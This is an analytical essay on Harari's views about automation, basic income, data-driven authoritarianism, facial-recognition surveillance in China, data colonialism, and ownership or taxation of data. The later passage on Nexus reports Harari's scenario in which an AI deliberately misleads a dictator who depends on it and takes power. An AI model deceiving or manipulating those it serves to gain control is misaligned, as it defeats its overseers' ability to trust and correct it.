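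Money may also fail to give people a sense of purpose. The book gives the example of ultra-Orthodox Jewish men in Israel who study scripture all their lives and never take a job. They are poor and live partly on state support, yet they report high life satisfaction. Harari takes this as evidence that people can do without work if they have a community and a purpose. But these men chose their way of life and their neighbours admire them for it, which would not be true of a truck driver whose employer has replaced him.

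Harari's most serious objection is to the word "universal", since nearly everyone who proposes a universal income means a national one. Bangladesh earns much of its income by sewing clothes for richer countries. If machines in those countries can make shirts more cheaply, Bangladeshi workers will lose their jobs, and the profits and tax revenue will go to California. American voters might agree to share that money with unemployed Americans, but Harari doubts that they would send it to Bangladesh.

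In the *Nature* essay, Harari warned that automation could undo much of the trade that poor countries depend on. Cheap labour has let these countries attract factories, so along with the jobs they would lose their usual route out of poverty. Their governments would also have the least money for retraining. Harari said in 2017 that he worried far less about the Swedes than about people in Ghana or Bangladesh, and a Swedish basic income, however generous, would not help them.

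## Does concentrated data favour dictatorship, and who should own the data?

In the *Atlantic* essay, Harari argues that the technology that makes workers unnecessary also makes them easier to watch and control. He also fears that dictatorships will become better than democracies at making decisions.

In his TED2018 talk, Harari traces the history of dictatorship through control of land, machines and data. He says dictatorship once meant that one ruler or a small oligarchy owned all the land, and later that a government or a small elite controlled too many of the machines. Now it means that too few people or organisations control too much data.

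After the talk, Anderson suggested that customers could at least abandon a company, which challenged the idea that it matters little whether a company or a state controls the data. Harari replied that if a company could shape people's deepest desires, they would believe those desires were their own and would not think of leaving. His answer depends on his claim about hacking, and the persuasion experiments have found nothing close to such control. For now Anderson's distinction holds, because a dissatisfied customer can delete an account without the risk of police action that a dissatisfied citizen may face.

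Anderson also asked whether the political turmoil had changed the forecast in *Homo Deus* that people would remake themselves with technology. Harari thought the turmoil made this likely to happen sooner, and more likely to happen at all, because people in a crisis take risks they would otherwise refuse. The two world wars had sped up dangerous technologies in the same way.

### Why central control used to fail

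Harari treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. A dictatorship sends information to one place and decides everything there, while a democracy with a market economy spreads most decisions among many people and institutions. In the twentieth century nobody could process all the information in one place fast enough to make good decisions, and he gives this as one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one.

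The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this argument in 1945. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, without anyone having to tell them why. A planner would have to find out about the shortage, learn what each factory needed and send out new instructions.

Harari adds that no law of nature makes centralized data processing worse. Machine learning improves with more data, so a government that ignored privacy and put everything about a billion people into one database would get much better algorithms than a country with partial records on a million. He expects the advantage to be especially large in medicine, if a government orders all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced.

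Medicine is a good example of his point. If a disease affects one person in a million, the smaller database contains about one patient and the larger one about a thousand, which is enough to start looking for a cause.

An economy is harder to centralise, because some of the information a planner needs doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. A baker learns how many people will pay extra for better bread by baking it and putting a price on it. A central computer that analysed every sale in the country would still have no sales data on bread that nobody had tried to sell. The government could order its own experiments, but the officials in charge would have good reasons to report success.

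### Frightened people produce bad data

In a 2019 blog essay, *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*, the political scientist Henry Farrell conjectured that AI may make the weaknesses of dictatorships worse. He was arguing against a growing belief in Washington that machine learning was turning China into an all-efficient state.

His argument starts with how algorithms can magnify bias. If the police already arrest members of one group more often, a program trained on arrest records will send more officers to that group's neighbourhoods. Those officers will make more arrests, and the new records will seem to prove the program right. This happens in democracies too, but there the victims can protest and others can point out the mistake. In a dictatorship those corrections are weak or absent, and officials are reluctant to tell a leader that his policy is failing.

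*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) extended the argument with examples from China. Beijing promoted local officials whose regions' economies grew quickly, so officials manipulated the growth figures or left debt and pollution to their successors. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities punished the doctor who raised the alarm and kept reporting no new cases until important political meetings had ended. A faster computer in Beijing would not have helped, because the local authorities had reasons to keep cases out of the system.

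In a later essay, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) names Harari as his target and calls him "usefully wrong". He describes a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. After decades of censorship, people avoid writing what they would say in a crisis, so a model trained on their posts has trouble recognising it. Training the model on more censored posts barely improved it, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly.

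This directly tests the idea that more data improves a dictator's algorithms, and the result goes against Harari. It also suggests a way around the problem, since a regime can use honest data from freer countries. A government that records people's purchases, journeys and private messages also depends less on what they are willing to say in public.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Facial recognition works even when fear changes what people write. The best evidence for Harari's view comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, a study of facial recognition in China. They combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts, and looked for contracts with the country's 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

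Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. To find out whether it worked, the researchers tested whether weather that normally favours protest had less effect in places where the police already owned more AI. Storms, rain and wind affect whether people protest on a given day, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, and the police can't control them. The researchers couldn't simply compare places that had a lot of facial recognition with places that had little, because the police buy it where they expect trouble.

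It did. With each quantity measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, their simplest estimate comes to:

effect of protest weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI

The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI and 0.69, a quarter less, in one that is one standard deviation above average. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect was reduced by about half. Cameras without the AI didn't effectively suppress unrest, which supports Harari's view that the secret police of the past lacked the means to process what they collected. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either.

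The contracts also helped the companies. In the two years after a first police contract that followed unrest, a company released about ten more software products, or 49% more, many of them for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression and innovation can therefore support each other, contrary to the old hope that dictatorships would stifle the technology they need.

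The estimate of a quarter has a margin of error wide enough that the true effect could be close to zero, although the effect is clearer when cameras are included. The police also chose how much AI to buy, so places with more of it may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

Their results concern control, which is only half of Harari's argument. They don't show that a central computer makes better decisions than a market. The main analysis also leaves out purchases by the central and provincial governments, so it describes a fairly dispersed system in which local police departments buy software from competing companies.

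### More recent evidence

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that prediction will remain a problem for dictators even with better AI. A regime has to decide how suspicious someone must look before the system flags them. A low threshold catches more opponents but also many loyal or indifferent people, while a high one misses real threats. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are planning a revolt. It will probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 people who are not.

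China's health codes, which labelled people green, yellow or red during the pandemic, are an example of how such a system loses public trust. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, protests against pandemic restrictions broke out in several cities, and the government abandoned most restrictions within weeks. In Iran, cameras that detected women without a hijab didn't stop women from going without one, or prevent the mass protests of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

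These cases show that surveillance can't guarantee order, but they are compatible with the Chinese study. A technology can reduce small protests in ordinary times and still fail when millions of people are angry. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI is good at identifying someone whose picture the state already has. In 2019 the Moscow metro's cameras helped the police find Nikolay Glukhin, who had protested alone. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had by then stopped recognising the court.

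They may overestimate how much false alarms trouble a dictator. Harari gives an example from the West Bank, which he calls a working prototype of total surveillance. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning", and Facebook's software translated them as "Hurt them". Israeli forces arrested him and released him once they discovered the error. The mistake frightened him but did the authorities very little harm. Such mistakes may even make other people more careful about what they post.

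Harari has since argued that dictators also have reason to fear AI. In 2018 he wrote that AI would probably always obey its human masters. But in *Nexus*, his 2024 book on the history of information networks, he argues that a regime built on terror cannot terrorise a chatbot, which might start repeating things the regime forbids. He also gives the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him. A dictator who relied on one algorithm for information about his country would be in a similar position, and an AI could take power by manipulating him alone. In a democracy it would also have to deal with courts, newspapers and a parliament.

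Harari now agrees with Farrell that concentrating information creates a single point of failure, though Farrell worries that an algorithm might mislead the ruler by accident and Harari that it might do so on purpose.

### Data colonies and surveillance capitalism

Harari's argument about dictatorship also applies between countries. In his 2020 speech at Davos, he said that Britain, Japan and a few others industrialised first and then exploited much of the world, and that the leaders in AI could do the same. He asked his audience to imagine that someone in San Francisco or Beijing knew the entire medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in their country. He would call such a country a data colony, even if it were formally independent, because a foreign power could control it without sending soldiers.

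The threat comes from governments as well as from companies that collect data to sell advertisements. Valentin Weber's 2025 report *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* describes China as gathering unprecedented amounts of data for social control, from public and private sources at home and abroad.

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use a similar term, "data colonialism", in a broader sense. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019) they argue that companies now treat human life as a raw material they can freely take, as colonial powers once treated land and labour. They include people in rich countries as well as poor ones, so an American with a fitness tracker is among the colonised. Harari's colonies, by contrast, are states that lose their independence to other states.

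Shoshana Zuboff uses the term "surveillance capitalism" to describe how companies profit from personal data. In her account, Google discovered around 2001 that it held more information about its users than it needed to improve its search engine. It used the surplus to predict which advertisements people would click, and advertisers paid for the predictions. Other companies copied the method, and competition then pushed them to collect more data and to influence people's behaviour, since steering behaviour is the surest way to predict it.

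The comparison with colonies works less well for data than for cotton or gold, because data can be copied. A country whose hospital records go abroad still has them, though it loses their secrecy and perhaps the chance to build a business on them first. Harari's example of the judges and journalists is about blackmail, which would take only a small amount of very private data.

### Taxing data or owning it

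Harari wants governments to regulate the ownership of data but admits he doesn't know how. He asks whether the data about his DNA and his life belong to him, to a company, to the government or to humanity. He writes that nationalising data would weaken the big companies, but that history gives little reason to trust a government that is too powerful with it. He also notes that data is harder to regulate than land, because people can copy it endlessly and move it at the speed of light.

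In a 2020 paper, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti treat this ease of copying as an advantage. Two farmers can't grow different crops in the same field, but a hundred hospitals can train software on the same scan. Society gains when many organisations use the data, but a company that owns it may keep it from competitors. Jones and Tonetti conclude that it can be better for people to own their data, because they would weigh their privacy against the money and could sell the same record to several companies.

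That would weaken monopolies, as Harari wants, but it would do little for privacy, because each sale gives another organisation information about the seller. Someone who regrets selling her medical history can't undo the sale by buying it back, as she might try to do with a field, because she can't be sure that every copy is gone.

Ownership would also bring most people very little money. When a company estimates an average from *n* records, its typical error is proportional to 1/√*n*. If it already has a million records, one more reduces the error by about one part in two million, so the company loses almost nothing if a single person refuses to sell. Even if a company earned a billion dollars a year from the data of 100 million people and paid it all to them, each would receive ten dollars a year.

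Refusing to sell doesn't fully protect a person either. If her brother sends his DNA to a testing company, the company learns a good deal about hers. People could bargain together, as workers do in a union, and a group of ten million could noticeably affect a company by withdrawing. But the group would need someone to manage its data, and that person would control the data of ten million people.

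Zuboff rejects paying people for their data. She has compared it to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old may work instead of asking whether children should work at all.

A tax avoids some of these difficulties, because the government doesn't need to know what any one record is worth. Taxing each record would be a mistake, since a company could hold many copies of the same record, and the tax would discourage harmless uses. Taxing revenue is simpler. In July 2019, the month of the podcast, France adopted a 3% tax on what large technology companies earn there from online advertising and marketplaces. Poorer countries could do the same and keep a little of the money that would otherwise go to California, though the tax wouldn't replace the wages of a lost textile industry.

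Neither remedy deals with Harari's political fear. A company that pays a tax, or pays its users, still has the same information about the judges. Limits on what data anyone may collect, how long they may keep it and whether they may combine it with other records would address the danger more directly.

### Is data still the scarce asset?

Kai-Fu Lee, another guest in the same season of Anderson's podcast, has called data the new oil and China the new OPEC, as Farrell and colleagues recall. On that view, a country with more than a billion people and weak privacy protections should have a decisive advantage in AI. But since 2018, compute has also become a serious constraint.

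Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile updated in November 2026, estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and has the computing capacity of 81,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips.

Horinger reached that size in August 2026. The largest data centre in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record has since doubled every seven months. At that pace, the largest site in August 2026 would have had more than ten times Horinger's capacity. Comparing single sites is a rough way to compare countries, but Huawei is also far behind in making chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. AI chips need this memory to move data quickly. Over the same period, Epoch AI expects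 Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times.

In Harari's terms, politics has partly returned to the struggle over machines. Two companies can't run different programs on the full capacity of the same chip at the same time, so chips are more like land than data is. They are also much easier to regulate than data. Epoch estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, but satellites can't find a copied database. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

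Data still matters, because chips can't recognise a face without pictures to compare it with. Surveillance also needs far less compute than the most advanced AI models. The Chinese police departments in the study by Beraja and colleagues bought their systems between 2013 and 2019, years before anyone had built a data centre as large as Horinger. A shortage of chips may hold back China's best models, but it will do little to protect protesters from surveillance.
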